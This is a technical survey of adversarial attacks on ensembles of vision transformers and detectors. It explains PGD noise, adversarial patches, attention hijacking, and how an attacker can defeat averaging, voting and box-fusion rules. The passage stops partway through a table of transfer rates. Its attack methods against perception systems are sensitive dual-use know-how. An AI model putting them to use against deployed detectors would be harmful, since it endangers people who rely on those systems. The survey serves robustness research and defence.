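# Adversarial attacks that make fused vision transformers fail together

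## Vision transformers, fusion rules and what an attacker can do

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err. In computer vision, a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a model's answer from "pedestrian" to "vehicle". To guard against errors of any kind, engineers often run several models on the same scene and combine their outputs. The group is called an ensemble, each model is a member, and the procedure that turns their outputs into one decision is the fusion rule. An ensemble can correct an error when its members err on different inputs, but it helps little when one input makes most of them err together. An attacker will look for an input that causes such a joint failure.

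In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a typical ensemble of this kind from six object detectors for aerial images, each containing a vision transformer. They trained each detector on only one weather condition (rain, snow, fog, dust, maple leaves in the air, or none of these). They trained none of them on mixed weather, in which some detectors may be right where others are wrong.

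### From pixels to a label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The transformer comes from language processing, where it relates every word of a text to every other word.

A ViT first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches measuring $P$ pixels on a side, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. Each of these patches contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, the patch's token. The model puts one extra token at the front, the class token, which belongs to no patch and ends up holding a summary of the whole image. Because the tokens don't record where each patch lay, the model also adds a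 learned position vector to every token.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper. Each layer starts with self-attention. From every token the model computes three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(qk^\top/\sqrt{D_h}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av.$$

The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the second matters to the first. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$, where $D_h$ is the length of these vectors, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Each token's new content is then a weighted sum of the values of all the tokens. Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel, and then a small two-layer network processes each token separately. The attention heads and the network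 each add their result to the incoming token.

After the last layer, a classification head uses the class token to assign each class a probability. A detector must locate objects as well as classify them, so it needs a different head. The six detectors of Leiva and colleagues use the head from an older design, Faster R-CNN, which returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it detects.

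A convolutional network (CNN), the older model family, slides small filters across the picture. Each layer therefore combines only neighbouring pixels, and a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears in the frame. A ViT has almost none of this built in. Its position vectors start with no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, so it has to learn that layout during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image while others stayed local. Because less is built in, ViTs need more training data. With ImageNet alone, about 1.3 million photographs, they scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size, and they matched or beat the CNNs only with 14 to 300 million images.

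An attacker who changes one patch can affect every other token after a single layer of attention. In both ViTs and CNNs, every step from input to probability is a smooth calculation, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate how the output responds to each pixel.

### Faint noise, and how an attacker computes it

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Given a natural input $x$ and a measure of distance, an altered input $x'$ is adversarial if the model misclassifies it and its distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|x - x'\|_\infty$, so the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

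Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, set $\varepsilon$ at 0.031 for the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 0.062 for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In an ordinary 8-bit image, these limits are about 8 and 16 brightness steps out of 255. They count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Other papers don't always do this, so their figures may not be directly comparable.

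An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label and targeted if they want a particular one. The two differ mostly in difficulty against a single model, but the distinction matters more when several models vote, because fooled models do the most damage when they agree on the same wrong label.

To find the noise, an attacker turns the training procedure round. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the true label $y$ a low probability on image $x$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for its many-step version, projected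 gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and the starting point is either the original image or a random point within the budget. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, which are those with no entry beyond $\pm\varepsilon$. If a step takes a pixel value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge of the permitted range.

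The repetition makes a large difference. Mahmood and colleagues found that four ViTs still classified 38% to 56% of their CIFAR-10 test images correctly under FGSM, but none classified more than 1.8% correctly under PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD is a good yardstick, though it comes from two collections of small images and doesn't rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradient steps miss. Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which runs the attack on the training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

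### Fusion rules for classifiers

The attacker's problem depends on the fusion rule, which combines the members' outputs into one answer. The two most familiar rules are averaging and plurality voting, and they can disagree about the same scene. Averaging takes the mean of the probabilities that the $M$ members give to each class and returns the class with the highest mean. Plurality voting takes each member's top label and returns the most frequent one.

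Suppose three members choose between two classes. They give the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02, and the wrong class 0.45, 0.45 and 0.98. A majority vote picks the true class, two to one. Averaging picks the wrong class, with about 0.63 against 0.37, because the third member's high confidence outweighs the other two members' slight preference for the true class.

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities and an attacker drives one member's probability for the true class to zero, the remaining members must give that class more than $M/(2(M-1))$ on average to keep the prediction correct. That is 0.75 in an ensemble of three and 0.6 in an ensemble of six. The threshold is lower with many classes, as long as the other members' leftover probability doesn't fall on the attacker's chosen label. The attacker therefore has no fixed number of members to fool under averaging,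 and one may be enough.

Voting is not necessarily safer than averaging. If the three probabilities for the true class were instead 0.45, 0.45 and 0.98, the vote would be wrong by two to one, while the average would be right with 0.63. An attacker can defeat the vote with noise that pushes two members just across the decision boundary, or defeat the average by making one member extremely confident in a wrong class. Which attack is easier depends on the members.

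With voting, the number of members an attacker must fool is definite. If the fooled members all give the same wrong label and the rest are right, the attacker needs more than half, such as two of three or four of six. Fooling three of six produces a tie, which the tie-break rule decides. Leiva and colleagues break ties by confidence in their main version of the vote, which gives it some of averaging's weakness. The attacker needs fewer members if some are already wrong without being attacked, and more if the fooled members give different wrong labels. In an ensemble of seven, for example, three correct members outvote four that each give a different wrong label.

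Unanimity with rejection is stricter. The system accepts a label only if every member gives it, and otherwise marks the input as adversarial. An attacker who wants a wrong label accepted must fool all the members into the same error. But fooling one member is enough to make the system reject the input, and for a vehicle that has to act on what its cameras show, a rejection may be most of what the attacker wanted. The system also rejects many ordinary images, because members disagree on them even without an attack. Partly for this reason, Mahmood and colleagues preferred a random choice for their experiments. Under that rule, the system picks one member at random at run time and uses only its answer.

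If $k$ of $M$ members are fooled, a randomly chosen member is wrong with probability $k/M$, so the attack is certain to succeed only if it fools every member. In the example with 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02, the attack succeeds one time in three, whereas voting would always be right. Repetition also helps the attacker, since five independent draws from those three members give at least one wrong answer with probability 87%. This matters if a single bad frame can do harm.

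In the last design, each member passes on its internal features, the vectors that would normally enter its own head. One shared head, trained on the joined vectors, makes the decision. The members give no separate answers, so it makes little sense to count how many an attacker must fool. A disturbance in one branch may flip the result or have no effect, depending on the weights the shared head has learned. An attacker who has those weights can treat the whole arrangement as one large network and apply PGD unchanged.

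### Fusion rules for detectors

Six classifiers that label the same image can vote directly, but six detectors each return a list of boxes, and the system has to decide which boxes refer to the same object before any vote. The standard measure of whether two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

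Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, describe a matching procedure that works on live data. It lists the boxes from all members in decreasing order of confidence and processes them in turn. If a box overlaps an existing fused box with an IoU above a threshold, it joins that box's cluster; otherwise it starts a new one. The fused box's coordinates are the confidence-weighted mean of the coordinates in its cluster, and its confidence is the plain mean of their confidence scores. The procedure then multiplies each fused confidence by $T/N$, where $T$ is the number of boxes in the cluster and $N$ is the number of members. The threshold needs tuning. A value of 0.55 was close to the best on one collection of images, while the best values on another went up to 0.77.

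The older method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes those that overlap it heavily, regardless of how many members agree. The factor $T/N$ lowers the confidence of boxes that not all members report. This helps suppress phantom objects, since one that a single member of six reports with confidence 0.9 drops to 0.15. But it also helps an attacker hide real objects. If all six members would have reported an object at 0.9 and the attacker hides it from three of them, its confidence drops to 0.45, and a system that ignores everything under 0.5 will miss it.

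Box matching also gives the attacker an opening that doesn't exist with classifiers. If one of two identical boxes shifts sideways by 30% of its width, their IoU falls to 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, just under the 0.55 threshold. Every label is still correct, but the system now counts two objects, each with fewer votes.

Leiva and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by matching each detection to a true object in the annotated data at an IoU of 0.5 or more and dropping detections that matched nothing. If one member had several candidates for an object, they kept the box with the greatest overlap, whatever its label, to preserve real disagreements. This works well for studying label errors, but their scores leave out mismatched boxes and phantom objects, which a deployed system can't filter out this way because it has no annotations. They name the automatic removal of false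 detections as future work.

A detector can also miss an object entirely, and voting rules handle misses differently. The paper's basic plurality vote counts only the members that detected the object, so if three of six miss a car, two of the other three can decide its label. The quorum version requires more than half of all members, four of six, to detect the object. This stops a small group from deciding, but an attacker can then hide the car by making three members miss it, whereas the basic vote would report the car even if only one member detected it. A strict version counts "no detection" as a vote like any other.

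The table gives the number of members an attacker must fool, assuming that all members would otherwise be right and that the fooled ones make the same error.

| Fusion rule | Wrong label, three members | Wrong label, six members | No answer, six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | one can suffice | one can suffice | not possible for a classifier |
| Plurality | two | four (three tie) | all six silent |
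| Quorum | two | four (three tie) | three silent |
| Strict vote | two | four (three tie) | four silent (three tie) |
| Unanimity with rejection | three | six | one |
| Random choice | one in three per fooled member | one in six per fooled member | one in six per silent member |
| Shared head | no fixed number | no fixed number | no fixed number |

These member counts don't measure how hard each additional member is to fool. If the noise that fools one ViT usually fools the next, making an attacker fool four instead of one adds little protection.

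### What the attacker knows and can change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An attack's success rate has no clear meaning without one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists six attacker capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks. Two of these concern deceiving a trained model: control over its inputs, and the ability to query it and read the answers. The other four concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and its source code.

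An attacker has the most knowledge in a white-box attack, with access to the design and weights of every member model and the ability to compute their gradients. "Black-box" covers everything short of that. The attacker may see probabilities or only final labels, may have many queries or none, and may or may not have the training data. Mahmood and colleagues tested two black-box attackers with considerable access. One could send 10,000 queries for each image and adjust the noise after every answer. The other had all of the training data, used the ensemble's answers to train a substitute model, and ran a white-box attack on the substitute, hoping the resulting images would also fool the ensemble.

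An attacker may also know the fusion rule. Averaged probabilities change smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker with the weights can run PGD on the average directly. A vote changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and colleagues describe this kind of problem as gradient masking, where the attack stalls even though harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the vote can instead blend the gradients of the members' own losses.

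For that reason they advise every tester to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted through queries. Fresh randomness at run time meets both conditions, so choosing a member at random can count as a legitimate defence, provided the attacker knows the list of members and the odds and lacks only the outcome of the draw. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because the attacker can subtract the expected answer from the output and recover the vector.

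Most laboratory work lets the attacker add faint noise to the whole image. This requires access to the pixels after the camera has recorded them, which few real attackers have. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as a minimum test. They argue that a system that fails against small, bounded noise will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attack, although withstanding such noise proves much less.

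A visible patch is closer to what someone could do outdoors. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial detectors, considers an attacker who wants their own car to go undetected and controls only a small part of the scene. It tests one version of this attacker who has a public pre-trained model and comparable training data, and another who has the defender's actual weights and method. Patches lose some of their effect when they are printed and photographed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) optimises patches on a computer, then prints them and photographs them from the air. Simulating varied weather during the optimisation did not necessarily make the patches work better. If all members of an ensemble share one camera, though, whatever part of the pattern survives printing reaches all of them.

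An attacker may also be limited to one of several sensors. Suppose one member reads a colour camera, another reads an infrared camera, and the attacker can alter only the colour image. The infrared member still gets a clean input, so a vote between the two is at worst a tie. This protection depends on each member reading a different camera, not on the number of models. Leiva and colleagues also paired a colour detector with an infrared one, but they ran both detectors on every image, whichever camera it came from, so a single altered image would reach both.

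## Theory: why different models fail on the same input

The usual calculation of what voting gains treats the members' errors as independent. Take five members that each fail on 20% of inputs, and let those that fail always give the same wrong label. The majority is wrong when at least three fail, which under independence has probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2+\binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8+0.2^5 = 0.0512+0.0064+0.0003 = 0.0579.$$

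If five models each have a 20% error rate and fail independently, a majority vote cuts the rate to 5.8%. If they always fail on the same inputs, the rate stays at 20%. Real ensembles probably fall in between. If there is a 50% chance that all five share one outcome, and they fail independently otherwise, the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5.8% = 12.9%. Adding members then helps little. With eleven, the independent rate drops to 1.2%, but the mixed rate drops only to 10.6%, and no number of members brings it below 10%.

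These figures are averages over random inputs, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose three of the five models fail together on one in every million noise patterns within the budget. Sensor noise would almost never produce such a pattern, so the ensemble would look safe in tests on noisy images. An attacker who follows the models' gradients might still find such a pattern within a few dozen steps. The ensemble's security depends on whether a harmful pattern exists within the budget and how hard it is to find, and an error rate on random inputs is a poor guide to either.

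A linear model illustrates how much more an attack can change a score than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a sum of pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If random noise moves each value up or down by $\varepsilon$, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\varepsilon$, or $388\varepsilon$. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight changes the score by $150{,}528\,\varepsilon$, which is 388 times as much.

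### Zero transfer does not rule out joint failure

An adversarial example transfers if it was made against one model and also fools another. The transfer rate is the share of examples that do so. This rate may not be a reliable test of independence. Even if attacks on member A never fool member B, and attacks on B never fool A, the pair may not be safe, as a four-pixel example shows.

Suppose model A scores an image with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and model B with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), and each chooses the true class whenever its score is positive. The gradient of each score is its list of weights. The dot product of the two gradients is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so they are orthogonal (at right angles).

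| Change to the four pixels | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on A: (−ε, −ε, −ε, −ε) | −4ε | 0 |
| Best attack on B: (−ε, ε, −ε, ε) | 0 | −4ε |
| Joint attack: (−ε, 0, −ε, 0) | −2ε | −2ε |

The joint attack changes only the two pixels on which the members agree. If both clean scores are $1.5\varepsilon$, the transfer rate is zero in both directions, but this small change still fools both members.

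Orthogonal gradients do help the defender somewhat. The two scores add up to twice the first pixel plus twice the third, and this total can fall by at most $4\varepsilon$, so no change within the budget can lower both scores by more than $2\varepsilon$ each. If both clean scores were $3\varepsilon$, the attacker could fool either member alone but not both at once.

The same reasoning extends to larger ensembles, and is simpler when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). When $k$ linear members have orthogonal gradients of equal length, the best joint attack lowers each member's score by $1/\sqrt{k}$ of what an attack on that member alone would achieve. An attacker needs four of six members to win a plurality vote, and $1/\sqrt{4}$ is one half. Perfect orthogonality would therefore force the attacker to double the budget, which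 helps the defender but gives much less protection than members that fail independently.

### What gradient similarity and smoothness guarantee

Real networks are not linear, so their gradients change as the attacker alters the image. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) proves bounds on transfer that account for this. It considers two classifiers, $F$ and $G$, and a targeted attack that changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The attack transfers if both models label the clean image correctly and both give the altered image the attacker's chosen label $y_t$.

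Their measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposed. $\overline{S}$ is the largest cosine over all inputs and labels, and $\underline{S}$ is the smallest. They assume that both models are $\beta$-smooth, which means that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta d$. A small $\beta$ means a gently curved loss. For the upper bound they also assume that no gradient is longer than $B$. Then

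$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the target label on any clean input. The bound holds only when $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

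The proof depends on how closely one change can align with two gradients. To succeed, the change must raise both models' loss for the true label. If the gradients point in different directions, it cannot fully align with both, and along at least one of them it has at most $\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}$ of its full effect. For orthogonal gradients this fraction is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, the same as for two linear members. The term $\beta\varepsilon^2$ accounts for curvature. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, converts the average losses into a probability. The argument does not depend on how the attacker found the change, so the bound, unlike a measured transfer rate, also covers joint attacks.

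Some made-up numbers show how much each part matters. Suppose the clean losses sum to 0.2, with $\ell_{\min}=3$, $\varepsilon B=1$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.2$. The bound is 25% for identical gradients and 18% for orthogonal ones. If the gradients are identical but half as long, it is 11%. If they are orthogonal but the curvature term rises to 1.2, the bound is more than 200%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

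Gradient diversity alone is not enough to stop models from failing on the same input. A gradient describes the loss around one point, and if the loss curves sharply, the gradient can be quite different a short distance away, still within the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues point out that two decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together and still be orthogonal almost everywhere. They can be like two staircases climbing the same slope out of step, with each flat tread of one beside a vertical riser of the other. The surfaces are at right angles at every height, but a path through the slope crosses both. When Yang and colleagues trained an ensemble for low gradient similarity alone, it kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against one-step FGSM and 0.0% against 50-step PGD with half the budget.

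The theorem is more useful for identifying which properties matter than for certifying that a particular pair of models is safe. In the targeted version, $\ell_{\min}$ is the minimum over every possible input, so a natural image of the target class, to which both models correctly give a low loss, would bring it close to zero. The experiments all used ResNet-20, a small CNN, so they don't show how smooth vision transformers are or how similar their gradients are.

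The lower bound gives conditions under which transfer must happen:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha)-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

The attack fails against $F$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' clean error rates. The quantities $c_F$ and $c_G$ measure how far each model's loss for the target label must move before the model predicts that label, divided by the length of the gradient and adjusted for curvature. The last term disappears when the two models' gradients always point the same way, which fits the intuition that similar models fail together. But the guarantee applies only to very similar models. The loss for the target label normally has to fall, so $c_G$ is normally negative, in which case the right-hand side can be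 positive only if the cosine between the gradients exceeds 0.5 at every input and every label.

Yang and colleagues also tried to derive shared failure from accuracy alone, for two-class problems. Suppose both models err on at most a share $e$ of natural inputs, and an attack fails against $F$ with probability at most $a$. Their theorem then bounds the attack's failure rate against $G$ by $a+2e+\rho$. Here $\rho$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between natural and attacked inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the noise doesn't change the true label, the event "$F$ errs" has probability at most $e$ on natural inputs and at least $1-a$ on attacked ones, so $\rho$ must be at least $1-a-e$. The bound on the failure rate is then at least $1+e$, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds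 1. Accurate models may well have decision boundaries close to each other, but the theorem doesn't establish that an attack that works on one will also work on the other.

### Fooling a model that the attacker has never seen

An attacker without the members' weights has to aim at models in general. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, analyse an attacker who optimises one image against several substitute models at once. They imagine a population of all the models that training could have produced, and average the loss of an altered image over this population. The transferability error is the gap between the highest average loss possible within the budget, $L^*$, and the average loss of the image that the attacker actually found. A smaller error means a better attack. Under squared loss it splits into

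$$\text{transferability error} = L^* - \left(\bar f(x)-y\right)^2 - \mathrm{Var}\,f(x),$$

where $y$ is the true label, $f(x)$ is one model's prediction for the altered image, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average prediction.

Yao and colleagues call the squared term vulnerability and the variance diversity. Suppose the true label is 1, the wrong one is −1, and three models output −1, −0.5 and 0 for the altered image. The average prediction is −0.5, so vulnerability is $(-1.5)^2 = 2.25$ and the variance is about 0.17. The two add up to 2.42, the models' average squared error. This is the usual division of squared error into bias and variance, applied to a population of models.

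They conclude from this that an attacker should choose substitutes that are both strong and diverse. Diversity among the substitutes helps the attacker because noise that fools a varied set is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one model. They compare this to ordinary ensembles, which tend to generalise better to new data when their members are more diverse. They also derive an upper limit on the error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of substitutes, as long as the substitutes don't depend on each other too strongly.

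A low transferability error does not guarantee that the models fail together, though. If three models answer −1, 1 and 1, the attack has fooled only one of them, and the average squared error is 4/3, or 1.33. If all three answer −0.1, the attack has fooled every one, but the average is only 1.21. The first attack is better by this measure, even though it would fail against a majority vote. The decomposition therefore does not fully capture the attacker's goal when the ensemble votes.

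The experiments also suggest that the variance matters little in practice. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on three datasets of small images, varying the design, the alterations to the training images and the strength of regularisation, and used groups of them to attack a larger CNN. The attacks succeeded more often with more substitutes, up to 18 per attack. But the variance was about a tenth of the loss, and about a hundredth on CIFAR-10 when they varied the number of substitutes, so most of the gain came from pushing the average prediction further from the truth. They tested only CNNs and multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers), not transformers.

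### Fragile features in common data

None of these results explains why separately trained models have similar gradients. One possible cause is the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that are highly predictive of the label but brittle and meaningless to people. The paper reports that these features are widespread in standard image collections.

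A pattern can be both reliable and fragile if it is spread thinly over many pixels. Imagine two classes of 224 × 224 colour images that differ by a fixed pattern of ups and downs, one brightness step out of 255 in size, with the signs reversed between the classes. Individual values vary by about 50 steps for unrelated reasons, so nobody could see the pattern. But if that variation is independent from value to value, averaging over all 150,528 values shrinks it to about 0.13 steps, and a model that has learned the pattern will almost never be wrong. An attacker who changes each value by just two steps turns the pattern of one class into that of the other. (In real photographs neighbouring pixels vary together, so the separation would be less clean.)

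Training for accuracy rewards every model in the ensemble for learning a pattern that predicts the label, whatever the model's architecture or random starting point. Noise that reverses the pattern then pushes all the models towards the same wrong label, so a plurality vote fails. Using different architectures helps only if the models learn different patterns.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs*, by Ilyas and colleagues, suggests that fragile and robust features are separate kinds, so a defender might hope to train some members without the fragile kind. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and uses this connection to build targeted examples that transfer well. If so, a member may not be able to drop the fragile features without losing some of what it needs. The evidence of Ilyas and colleagues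 can't come from ViTs, which appeared a year later, but we can infer that their argument may well apply to ViTs because it doesn't depend on architecture.

### Shared pretrained weights and shared teachers

Members may also have a common origin. Developers often take a model already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own task. Two members that start from the same weights could still have similar gradients after fine-tuning.

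A linear example shows the effect of shared pretrained weights. Both members start from the same weights, and fine-tuning adds an adjustment to each, at right angles to the original weights and to the other member's adjustment. If each adjustment is half as long as the original weights, the cosine between the members' gradients is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. A joint attack then has about 95% of the effect on each member that an attack on that member alone would have. Real fine-tuning may not follow this geometry, and none of the works in this section measures the effect in ViTs with shared pretrained weights.

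The closest evidence concerns models with shared teachers. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) ask how many altered versions of one input an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of models. A model counts as fooled if at least one version fools it. If the same version fools every model, the pool has a common weakness.

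One experiment compared three pools of handwritten-digit classifiers. Models in the least varied pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the middle pool also differed in training data and procedure, and those in the most varied pool differed in architecture as well. The most varied pool took clearly more attacks to fool. It was also slightly more accurate and included CNNs alongside perceptrons, so part of its advantage may come from models that are individually harder to fool.

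They then took 20 models from the varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 digit images labelled by a single CNN. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. This supports the idea that a shared teacher can make models' weaknesses more alike without making any one model weaker. A majority vote could still withstand the attacks, though. If two attacks together fool 17 of the 20 models, one of them must fool at least nine, but a majority is 11.

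The transformers in their work are language models. For eight of them, fine-tuning on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another language model, lowered the average number of attacks needed to break all eight from 5.41 to 4.07. In a separate pool of ten smaller models, the number needed to break 85% fell by 15.0%, but individual robustness also fell by 5.3%, so the shared teacher seems to have weakened the individual models as well as making their failures more alike. These attacks alter the wording of a request, and it's hard to say how far the result applies to noise in images.

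### Attention as a common weak point

The last proposed cause is self-attention, which is specific to the transformer architecture. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who controls one visible patch of the image and uses it to draw the attention of every other token.

If a query matches the keys of all 197 tokens equally well, each token gets about 0.5% of the weight. For one token to get 99%, its key has to score about 10 points above the rest, because softmax weights grow exponentially with the score. The attacker therefore changes the patch so that its key moves towards the queries. If the queries are close together, a single move raises the patch's score with nearly all of them. The tokens then mostly copy content from the attacker's patch, and the rest of the scene has little influence on the result.

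Lovisotto and colleagues used artificial inputs to test when a single token can easily capture a transformer's attention. The attacker could alter one token, which had to draw at least 99% of the attention of more than 95% of the queries. The attacker needed a smaller change when the query and key matrices were larger in scale, the vectors were longer, or the average input was further from zero. An average far from zero separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters, so a single key that moves towards the queries stands out from the rest. Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of a trained ViT-Base, the combined query and key matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. By the sixth layer, the factor is only about 5.

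Ordinary PGD tends to miss this weakness. The gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the one through the values, so PGD mostly changes what the patch contributes and has little effect on how much attention it gets. Lovisotto and colleagues instead optimised the scores before the softmax. With patches covering 0.5% of the image, about the area of one 16-pixel patch, they reduced a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet to as little as 0%. They also brought DETR, a transformer-based detector, below 3% on the standard measure of detection quality.

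This is direct evidence from vision transformers, but the attacker targeted one model at a time and had full access to each. Every ViT with dot-product attention may be vulnerable to this kind of attack, but not necessarily to the same patch. Members with different weights have queries in different regions, so a patch that captures the attention of one might have no effect on another.

Disturbances can also spread outside attention. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) compared how a single ViT-Base processed 500 clean images and their attacked versions, layer by layer. The differences were slight in the first three layers, grew through the middle ones and became large in the last three. They spread earlier and more strongly in the small networks that process each token separately than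 in the attention blocks. But this attack applied faint noise and had full access to the model, whereas Lovisotto and colleagues replaced a patch. Attention may be the main weak point for visible patches and matter less for faint noise over the whole image.

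## Measurements of how often attacks carry over between architectures

Theory doesn't settle how often real vision transformers fail on the same attacked image, so researchers have measured it. Mahmood and colleagues made an early large comparison between ViTs and CNNs in 2021, with eight models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and seven on ImageNet. For each pair of models they picked 1,000 images that both classified correctly, altered them with a white-box attack on one model (the source), and gave the results to the other (the target). The transfer rate from source $C_i$ to target $C_j$ is

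$$t_{i,j}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[C_j\left(A_{C_i}(x_k,y_k)\right)\neq y_k\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $A_{C_i}$ is the attack on the source, and the bracket equals 1 if the target's label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Any wrong label counts, so the rate doesn't show whether the two models make the same error, which strongly affects the result of a plurality vote.

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* tests every pair of models with three attacks, FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), and reports the highest transfer rate. MIM works like PGD but carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, so small bumps in the loss have less effect on its direction. The paper's supplemental material splits the results by attack. From ViT-B-16 to ViT-L-16 on CIFAR-10, FGSM transferred 43.1% of the time, PGD 46.1% and MIM 88.9%.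 Testing only PGD would have given about half the highest measured rate. A low rate may simply mean that the attack was poorly suited to transfer, and attacks designed to transfer can raise the rates further.

### Transfer within and between model families

The eight CIFAR models were four ViTs, two ordinary ResNets (a common type of CNN), and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are CNNs pretrained, like the ViTs, on the large image collection ImageNet-21K. One of the ViTs was a hybrid that combines self-attention with a ResNet. In the ViT names, B means 12 layers, L means 24, and the number is the patch width in pixels. The table gives transfer rates on CIFAR-10 for six of the eight models. Where source and target have the same name, they are separately trained copies.

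| Source | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | Hybrid ViT | BiT-50x1 | ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 95.8% | 84.1% | 75.5% | 34.9% | 60.8% | 18.6% |
| ViT-B-16 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 88.9% | 22.6% | 43.4% | 13.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 55.6% | 78.4% | 89.6% | 30.3% | 42.5% | 13.0% |
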